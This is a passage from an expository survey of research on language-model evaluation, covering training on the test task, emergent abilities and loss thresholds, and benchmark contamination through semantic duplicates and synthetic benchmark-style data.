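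Llama 3 8B was also at a disadvantage in matching the larger model, because Meta trained it on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for Llama 2 70B and 20 for Chinchilla. For the same compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss for a model with so few parameters and so much training text. If newer models matched older ones despite this, something else about them had probably improved, such as their training text. A θ near zero could therefore mean that a real improvement offset the higher loss from making models small.

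### The assumptions behind the causal claim

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further than saying that practice and scores are related. They argue that newer models lead mainly because they practised more. In their causal model, T is the amount of training on the test task:

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε.

The functions f and g describe the effects of compute, δ and ε are random errors, and η is a constant. Newer models may score higher because they had more training on the test task (φ), each unit of which raises accuracy by γ, or because they are better for some other reason (ψ).

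T can't be measured, but the researchers argue that fine-tuning sets it to roughly the same value for every model. Any remaining difference between newer and older models is then an estimate of ψ. How much each model gained from fine-tuning shows how much practice it had been missing, which gives an estimate of the effect through T.

| Part of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
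| Through practice | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (standard error 3.2) |
| For any other reason | −0.4 points (standard error 0.9) | 0.0 points (standard error 3.2) |

The estimates in the last row are close to zero, but the one for GSM8K is imprecise. Its standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +6 points. Newer models could therefore have had a real advantage of several points on GSM8K without this analysis detecting it. The MMLU estimate is compatible with only a much smaller advantage.

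The argument also depends on fine-tuning on the test task after pretraining having about the same effect as mixing test-task data into pretraining. The success of the experiment with older models supports this, at least for benchmark scores, but doesn't show that the two kinds of training change a model in the same way.

Further training on the test task must also stop helping after a while. Otherwise, a model that had already trained on it would stay ahead after every model received the same additional training. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that the additional training was sufficient there. The remaining gap on MMLU-Pro suggests that it wasn't sufficient for every format.

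The equations also assume that a given amount of practice adds the same number of points to every model. This may not hold, because in Meta's experiment with Llama 3, late training that included the GSM8K and MATH training sets helped the 8-billion-parameter model much more than the 405-billion-parameter one. The assumption may be adequate for the 56 models here, most of which are fairly small, but it probably fails for models that already answer nearly everything correctly.

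### Could equal practice hide real skill?

Practice on 600,000 maths problems can teach maths as well as format, and the causal model counts both as effects of training on the test task (T). The disappearance of the GSM8K gap therefore shows that older models could catch up with a modest amount of training, but not that newer models lacked mathematical skill.

The concern is less serious for MMLU. An older model could easily learn to match letters with options from thirty million tokens of questions, but it could hardly learn 57 subjects from them. The cloze results also show that the older models already had similar knowledge to the newer ones.

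Fine-tuning removed the differences between models with similar compute, but models with more compute still scored much higher. The regression explained about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, up from 94% before. Scores also began to rise above chance at lower levels of compute, which matters for claims about emergent abilities.

The definition of training on the test task is broad enough to include choosing a data mixture for its benchmark results, which might make a model better at many things. In experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, selecting web pages for a wide range of benchmarks also improved scores on benchmarks that they hadn't targeted. So even if a model's lead on a benchmark came from training on the test task, the model may also be better at other tasks.

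Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

People who download a model and ask it for help benefit if it recognises a question and answers it. Turning a word problem into the right calculation is useful too, however the model learned to do it. Choosing between four letters is much less useful outside exams, so the lead on GSM8K probably mattered more to users than the lead on MMLU.

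If someone plans to use a model as it is, the original score is more relevant, provided that the test resembles the job. The adjusted score is usually more informative for choosing a model to fine-tune or comparing pretraining methods.

### Rankings after practice on 24 benchmarks

Equal practice might also make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. This training was closer to the test than the MMLU practice in the earlier study.

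They compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) ÷ all pairs.

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on the order of half the pairs, as random rankings would on average. A τ of 0.52 means they agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%.

| Rankings compared | τ as released | τ after equal practice |
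|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, all models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| A benchmark and loss on recent text | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average benchmark score and average loss on recent text | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Two benchmarks, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Two benchmarks, models with 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five solved examples in the prompt helped less, raising the overall average from 0.52 to 0.61.

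Zhang and colleagues measured loss, in bits per byte, on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and summaries of scientific papers from 2025, after all the models had been released. They left out the Gemma models because the evaluation program gave unreliable results for them. For the models as released, loss predicted benchmark rank only moderately well. The two rankings agreed much more closely after all the models received the same additional training, which for loss meant fine-tuning on the same kind of text.

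For base models, the original loss predicted benchmark rankings after practice with a τ of 0.78, even without fine-tuning on the text. This suggests that loss still contains a good deal of information about what a base model can learn to do, even when its published scores don't reflect it. However, the increase from 0.48 to 0.78 overstates the effect of practice, because the lower figure also includes instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text and better at benchmarks. For instruction-tuned models, the original loss predicted rankings after practice with a τ of only 0.51.

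Much of the agreement also comes from the range of model sizes. The smallest model has 70 million parameters and the largest has 14 billion, so almost any reasonable test should put many pairs in the same order. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks agreed on the order of only about 64% of pairs after practice, up from 60%. Zhang and colleagues expected less agreement here, because compute strongly affects what a model can achieve and varies less within such a group. But developers often have to choose between models of similar size, and the ranking of these models on one benchmark still poorly predicted their ranking on another.

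Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt worked on both studies, so the follow-up isn't an independent replication. Most of its benchmarks consist of short questions with fixed answers, and it doesn't test whether the rankings hold for writing or long programming tasks. The method is hard to apply to many current systems because some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

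## Does training on the test task explain emergent abilities?

A well-known claim about language models is that some abilities are missing from small models and appear quite suddenly in larger ones. Training on the test task is relevant to this claim because it lets models with less compute score above chance.

The claim that language models have emergent abilities comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's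 LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations.

MMLU showed the same pattern. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³, scored well above chance. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that a model must pass a certain size before it can answer knowledge questions on many subjects.

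"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" doesn't claim that abilities emerge at a fixed model size, and suggests that better training data might lower the size needed. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had not. PaLM differed from them in both data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

### How scoring can create a jump

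Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many of the tests give credit only for an exact match, so when the answer is several tokens long, steady progress on each token can look like a sudden leap.

Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. For a series of invented models:

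| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Each of the first four steps improves the model by one token. The first two steps together add less than 3 points to the exact-match score, and the fourth adds 24. Someone who tested only the three weakest models might conclude that they lacked the ability.

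Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this kind of gradual progress in addition problems, where larger models got more of the digits right. Wei and colleagues had also seen signs of it on six of their emergent tasks, where the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

The same effect can build up over the steps of a longer problem. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero until a sudden rise between EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5 14B. It suggests that the jump may have come from errors accumulating across steps. But those two models come from different companies, so differences in their training data could also have contributed.

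Metrics that give partial credit can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. Token edit distance, which measures how far an answer is from the correct one, improved steadily at first and then levelled off. It was a poor guide to exact-match scores, because an answer can have most of its letters in the right place and still be wrong.

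The p¹⁰ calculation also doesn't apply to MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Accuracy can still hide gradual progress there, because raising the correct letter's probability from 10% to 24% doesn't change the score if another letter is still more likely. Testing for such progress requires a score based on the probabilities.

### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested for emergent abilities by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. Three models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between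 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token.

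Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it appears only in models below some level of loss. If η (eta) is the threshold and L is the loss, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an unlimited model would still have and N₀ and α are constants. Setting this equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that reaches the threshold:

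N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Loss can fall perfectly smoothly as models grow, and the ability will still appear only above that size.

To find out whether accuracy was hiding earlier progress, the researchers scored MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways. One was the probability of the correct letter. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options and averages the total over the questions. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores

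0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model's Brier score can fall without the model learning any answers. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% and each of the other three letters 10% on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, its Brier score is 1.02. Moving to 25% for every letter lowers the score to 0.75, although the predictions still don't depend on the question.

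Du and colleagues saw a fall of this kind above the threshold, but the score did not beat 0.75 until the loss dropped below about 2.2. The probability of the correct letter began to rise at about the same point. So the choice of metric can explain jumps on tests with long answers, but it doesn't seem to explain the jump on MMLU.

### Moving the threshold with practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer another explanation, that small models score at chance partly because they have had too little training on the task. To test this, they fine-tuned the models from before November 2023 on the same kinds of questions as in their main comparison, and scored them at several points during fine-tuning.

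At each point, they estimated the compute at which scores start to rise above chance. They also fitted a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains.

| Benchmark | Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
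| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

On MMLU, training on 64,000 examples of the test task lowered the compute at which scores began to rise by a factor of about 23, from roughly that of Pythia 6.9B to roughly that of Pythia 410M. A straight line also fitted the scores much better after this training, so small models' scores became a better guide to those of large models.

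The same number of examples lowered the GSM8K threshold only about fivefold. One likely reason is that a model can learn to choose a letter fairly quickly, while learning to solve word problems takes more training.

The lower threshold and the better fit are partly the same result. A straight line fits badly when many models' scores are flat at chance, and it fits better once most of those models score above chance.

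The evidence from weak models is also narrow. By the published parameter and token counts, seven of the older models were trained with less compute than the original MMLU threshold, and all seven were Pythia models, which had probably seen little text resembling MMLU. A small model trained on other text might have started to beat chance with less compute, even without practice on the test task.

### The same questions without letters

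Changing the question format tests more directly why MMLU scores jump. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag improved smoothly with compute in cloze form, with no emergence. In multiple-choice form, the same models stayed near chance up to about 10²² to 10²³ operations and then improved sharply. The jump remained when they used the Brier score, as it did on MMLU.

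A lack of scientific or everyday knowledge therefore can't explain the flat section. MMLU scores also improved more smoothly in cloze form.

This supports part of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since a different way of testing made the jump disappear. But their explanation is about scoring the same outputs differently, while switching to cloze form changes what the model has to do.

Format alone doesn't explain one result from Du and colleagues. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions about passages of text, and they describe their prompts for it as similar to those for MMLU. Yet RACE scores improved from the start, at losses where MMLU scores were still at chance. If choosing a letter had been the only obstacle, RACE scores should have stayed flat too. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because its questions don't supply the information the model needs, whereas a RACE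 passage does. Small models may therefore fail on MMLU because it combines an unfamiliar format with hard questions.

### A lower threshold is still a threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that emergence gradually disappears as models train on the test task. Their results clearly support a weaker claim, that the threshold for emergence moves to smaller models. The equation they used to locate the threshold assumes that one exists, so it can't show that there is none. Multiple-choice accuracy must also level off as models get weaker, because even a very weak model gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

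After training on 64,000 examples, only the two smallest Pythia models (70 million and 160 million parameters) were below the estimated compute threshold for MMLU. Two models are too few to show whether scores begin to rise suddenly or gradually at that scale. Testing this would require many more small models.

Unequal training on the test task also can't explain a jump in scores within a single family of models. Wei and colleagues note that the developers of families such as GPT-3 often trained every size on the same amount of text. The smaller GPT-3 models were therefore trained on about as much arithmetic as the 13-billion-parameter model, but only the larger model could do the problems. Size made the difference here, although more training on arithmetic might have allowed a smaller model to succeed too.

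*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) offers a related explanation. It argues that larger models are better at using the prompt to draw on patterns from their training data, and that an ability seems to emerge once a model can do this well enough for the task. If so, a large model might pick up MMLU's format from five examples in the prompt, while a small one has to train on thousands. That would fit the fine-tuning results, although those experiments weren't designed to test it.

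The evidence for moving thresholds also comes mostly from MMLU and GSM8K, with some support from ARC and HellaSwag. The study did not include three-digit arithmetic, word unscrambling or most of the other examples in the 2022 paper. On GSM8K, training can teach mathematics as well as format, so small models may have actually lacked the ability until they were trained on the task.

### The same loss on either side of the threshold

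If practice moves the threshold, a model's loss alone can't determine whether it has an emergent ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, provide the most direct evidence, because they measured thresholds in loss rather than compute. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and fitted this curve:

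score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, B is the score before that point, and A is the slope afterwards.

Fine-tuning on a task raised E, the loss below which models beat chance, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. Models of different sizes moved by the same amount if they had started with the same loss, so loss still predicted scores well among models with equal amounts of fine-tuning. But if only one of two copies of a model was fine-tuned, that copy could beat chance while the other didn't, even though both had the same pretraining loss.

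This is a particularly clear form of decoupling. A curve fitted to unpractised models gives a score of 25% on MMLU for every loss above the threshold. If practice takes one of those models to 35%, its residual is 10 points, although its pretraining loss hasn't changed. (The fine-tuning may also change how well it predicts web text, which would alter the residual slightly.)

Because MMLU has no official training set, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models on its test questions and evaluated them on its separate validation questions. These training questions were much more similar to the evaluation questions than those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took from other benchmarks, and may also have taught the models some of MMLU's subject matter.

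Changing the pretraining data moved the threshold even without fine-tuning. OpenLLaMA's second version differs from the first only in its training text. Snell and colleagues compared the two by their loss on C4 and found that the second version began to beat chance on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss. They take this as a sign that the second version's training data was better. It could also mean that the new data contained more questions and answers, or that it was less like C4, which would raise the loss without making the model less able.

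None of this contradicts what Du and colleagues found, because they trained all their models on the same mixture of text. They warn that losses from different training data aren't directly comparable, and that training models to follow instructions can improve MMLU and GSM8K scores. Their threshold of 2.2 nats should be read as a result for one dataset and tokenizer, not as a loss that every model must reach before it can do grade-school mathematics.

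### Sudden learning when the data stays the same

Whether abilities really appear suddenly is still contested, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes in its October 2026 overview. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that they can, for reasons unrelated to scoring or practice on the test task. It compared training runs that started from different random parameters and found that abilities appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs.

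Each ability appeared when the model learned a useful attention pattern, a rule for which earlier tokens to use. Copying the learned pattern into an earlier version of the model could make the ability appear sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more runs, which would help explain why an ability might seem to require a large model.

Training on the test task could still matter if it helps a model learn these patterns. Snell and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning speeds up a sudden change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. For MMLU, the cloze results favour the second possibility, since the model has much of the knowledge before it can answer by choosing a letter. No similar evidence settles the question for GSM8K.

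Training data doesn't seem to fully determine when abilities appear, either. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word, and tasks that combined several of them. Models reached a given accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even when their data mixtures differed. They usually learned combined tasks after the simple tasks that made them up. This suggests that some skills depend on others, whatever the mixture. But a developer might still change the order by adding thousands of examples of one task.

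### Forecasting abilities that models don't yet have

Moving the threshold can also help researchers forecast it. Snell and colleagues found that it followed a simple formula,

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To forecast the threshold for a model with no fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

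They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter models, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked it against the larger ones. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold. They then left out the better-trained copies to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could forecast the threshold from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it could do so only from models with about half the compute needed.

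They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16% of the problems. The formula predicted a threshold of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a larger model on Llama 2's data. The forecast also applies only to that data, and a developer who added many programming exercises to the pretraining text would probably reach the threshold with a much smaller model.

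## Training on close variants of test questions: two experiments from 2026

Practice questions can resemble a test loosely, as most exam questions resemble MMLU, or so closely that little more than the wording differs. Two studies from 2026 examined training on very close variants. Thankaraj and colleagues tested whether synthetic problems written in the style of a benchmark raised models' skill as much as their scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a real model's training data for questions equivalent to test questions, then fine-tuned models on such questions to measure the effect.

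Thankaraj and colleagues use "benchmaxxing" to mean training on benchmark-like synthetic data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) also distinguishes benchmaxxing from training on copied test questions.

### Measuring how much a score is inflated

If practice makes a model better at grade-school maths, its accuracy should rise on GSM8K and on other problems that need the same maths. Thankaraj and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the Inflation Score. It needs a held-out set that requires the same capability as the benchmark, and a copy of the model trained without the extra data. If B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set, then

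Inflation Score = (B − H with the extra data) − (B − H without it).

These invented models show how it works:

| Extra training data | Benchmark (B) | Held-out set (H) | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 36% | 4 | |
| General maths textbooks | 52% | 47% | 5 | 1 |
| Problems in the benchmark's style | 58% | 41% | 17 | 13 |

The benchmark-style problems produced the highest benchmark score, a gain of 18 points, but only 5 of those points carried over to the held-out set. The textbooks added 12 points, 11 of which carried over.

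Subtracting the original gap corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. In the example, even the model with no extra data scores four points lower on the held-out set. The comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k had no such correction, so its designers had to match the difficulty of the two tests carefully.

The result still depends on the choice of held-out set. If the set copies the benchmark's style, training on close variants will raise both scores, and the inflation will seem small. If the set also requires a skill that the benchmark doesn't test, real improvement may look like inflation.

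Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic problems that closely imitate benchmark questions can inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself. The effect of training on a test set can be large. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), adding a single copy of the MATH test set to the pretraining data gave small models a better result than unlimited compute should have allowed without it. However, Thankaraj and colleagues' abstract doesn't give the size of the inflation, the number of synthetic problems or the number of test-set copies in the comparison, and it doesn't show that close imitations usually inflate scores as much as copies do.

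Co-author Ari Morcos has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs DatologyAI, which developed BeyondWeb. His *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (Morcos, 2026) argues that better training data raises accuracy and lowers the cost of running a model. His company could benefit if customers came to distrust carelessly made synthetic data, although the warning also applies to its own product. Another co-author, Pratyush Maini, suggested in 2023 that the choice of topics helped phi-1.5 on benchmarks.

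### The same calculation in a new story

Thankaraj and colleagues also built Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that changes the setting of each problem but keeps the structure of its solution. To take an invented example, if the original problem has Maya bake 3 trays of 12 biscuits and give away 8, the rewritten version might have a machine press 3 sheets of 12 brackets and an inspector reject 8. The calculation in both is 3 × 12 − 8 = 28.

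Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. Thankaraj and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts that work on the benchmark instead of robust reasoning. An audit of 46 open-weight models showed similar patterns, but the cause is harder to trace in those models because developers rarely release a version trained without the suspect data.

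A lower score on rewritten problems can have other causes. *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier paper, also altered GSM8K problems and argued that the resulting drops in scores showed pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two Claude models. It found large drops again, but they shrank drastically when it excluded problems in which the supposedly irrelevant information might reasonably have mattered. Factory-GSM may not have this flaw because it changes the setting instead. However, an unfamiliar setting could still make a problem harder to read, even for models without special preparation.

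*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a related method that generates new variants of GSM8K problems on every run, which makes it hard for developers to train on them in advance. The method changes the people, objects and relationships in a problem but keeps the original calculations and answer. The test could therefore miss some memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original answer might still get the new problem right.

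Training on problems modelled on a benchmark doesn't always produce narrow skill. *FLAMES*, a study of ten ways to generate maths problems, found that synthetic data based on GSM8K and MATH could also improve scores on harder, competition-level tests. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tested whether resemblance to GSM8K explained the gains from training on text that a Qwen model had generated. Models fine-tuned on the samples most like GSM8K questions improved on GSM8K by about as much as models fine-tuned on the rest. However, the study measured resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that BETR also used to compare texts, and Thankaraj and colleagues found that embeddings detect benchmark-adjacent data poorly.

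### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data used to turn the base model into a chat model, about 250 gigabytes in total.

They computed an embedding of each text, then compared every training text with every test question by cosine similarity:

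similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The maximum is 1.

Two questions can have a high similarity without being equivalent. Among the CodeForces matches, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and even above 0.8 only 60% to 85% were. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the closest matches and judge each pair. Compared with human labels, it tended to miss duplicates more often than it wrongly marked pairs as duplicates.

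These are the results from the second version of the paper, the latest:

| Benchmark | Questions | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 short Python tasks | Semantic duplicates of every task |
| CodeForces | 468 competitive programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 77.5% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Exact copies of about half, and few rewordings |
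| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | None |

The single closest match was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP tasks but only 28% of CodeForces tasks. Checking the 100 closest matches raised the CodeForces figure to 77.5% (it varies from 76% to 78% between versions). A larger sample of the pretraining data would probably have contained more duplicates.

What counts as a semantic duplicate matters a great deal here. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the training text related to the test question:

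| Relationship | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The same problem with its conditions reversed | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem that includes the test question | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

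The last row has the largest figure for both benchmarks, but it uses a loose definition of "duplicate". One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The two problems become the same if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is most of the difficulty. A student who learned the method from the second problem and used it on the first would have shown some understanding.

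Other matches are much closer but hardly surprising. One MBPP problem is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and any large collection of code will contain one. The matching function in Olmo's data computes the wrong volume, because it is in a C-like language where dividing the integer 4 by 3 gives 1.

The search shows that Olmo trained on material closely related to most of these questions, but it doesn't show that Olmo's scores depend on recalling that material. Before further training, the chat version of Olmo 3 solved only 46.4% of the MBPP tasks, even though its training data contained a duplicate of every task.

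### Why word-matching filters miss these questions

Olmo's developers had tried to remove test questions from the training data with an n-gram filter, as most developers do. Such a filter looks for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test questions. The runs are often 13 words long, as in Microsoft's checks of phi-1 and phi-4.

Changing a few words is enough to defeat such a filter. A 60-word question contains 48 overlapping runs of 13 words, and replacing every thirteenth word, only four words in total, changes all of them. Translating the question or retelling the problem with a different story also removes every match. Some test questions are too short for the filter. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has only ten words, so a 13-word filter can't match it without also using the code.

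Shorter runs would catch more rewordings, but they would also match harmless text. A filter for six-word runs would flag every exercise containing "write a function to find the". For phi-1, even the 13-word matches were all false alarms.

Spiesberger and colleagues examined what nine model reports disclosed about decontamination, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that the reports named matched text rather than meaning, with runs of 10 to 20 words where they gave a length. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a comparison of meaning but didn't explain it. (Nvidia's check of Nemotron 3.5's data, which used a language model as a judge, is a newer exception.)

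The researchers also trained two smaller language models to recognise duplicates. In tests, the one for MBPP found 89% of them and the one for CodeForces found 84%, with few false alarms. Developers could use such classifiers to filter their data, but they would have to decide how similar a text must be before they remove it, because removing every text that shares an algorithm with a CodeForces problem would remove much of what a programmer needs to learn.

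Thankaraj and colleagues tried a different kind of detector, based on what an example does to the model. In training, the gradient of the loss on an example shows how each parameter should change to make the model predict that example better. Suppose that g₁ is the gradient for a training example and g₂ is the gradient for a test question. After a small training step of size η on the first example, the loss on the test question changes by approximately

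−η (g₁ · g₂).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training the model on the training example also helps it answer the test question. The biscuit and bracket problems have few words in common, but they might require similar changes to the parameters.

Gradient similarity detected narrow preparation better than embeddings did, but imperfectly. A good maths lesson should also help with test questions, so a similar gradient isn't in itself a sign of narrowness. Thankaraj and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to look for concentrated signals, where much of the training pushes the model towards one benchmark. That normally requires access to both the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders could rarely do it.

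### Fine-tuning on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of training on duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the questions in one half, then tested it on both halves. They also chose a related benchmark as a control for each. The training data included worked solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

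MuSR's designers generated each murder mystery from a plan of facts about the suspects, so Spiesberger and colleagues could write a new story from the same plan. They could also change every fact about the innocent suspect without changing the murderer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, and replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they generated new descriptions and new Python solutions.

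| Benchmark and practice data | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | **TrueDetective** |
| No practice | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories from the same plans | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New stories, new facts about the innocent suspect | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | **ARC-Challenge** |
| No practice | | 36.9% | 50.1% |
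| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| **MBPP** | | | **HumanEval** |
| No practice | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| New descriptions and solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on close variants of test questions raised MuSR scores by up to 22 points. The model did just as well on mysteries whose variants it had not trained on, so it can't have answered those from memory. Since every mystery is built from the same kind of plan, the model may have learned a procedure, such as checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity.

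The teacher's worked solutions probably mattered a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%. In a shorter experiment with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, the trained models scored 81% to 83%, compared with 86% to 87% with Claude as the teacher. Both groups scored a few points below their teacher. Olmo seems to have learned each teacher's way of solving these mysteries, so not all of the gain comes from having seen equivalent questions.

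The MuSR results also show how much the Inflation Score depends on the held-out set. After practice on exact copies, the score rose by 21.9 points on the practised half and 21.3 on the other half. With the other half as the held-out set, the Inflation Score would be only 0.6. With TrueDetective, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points, it would be 22.5. (This assumes that the unpractised model did equally well on both halves.)

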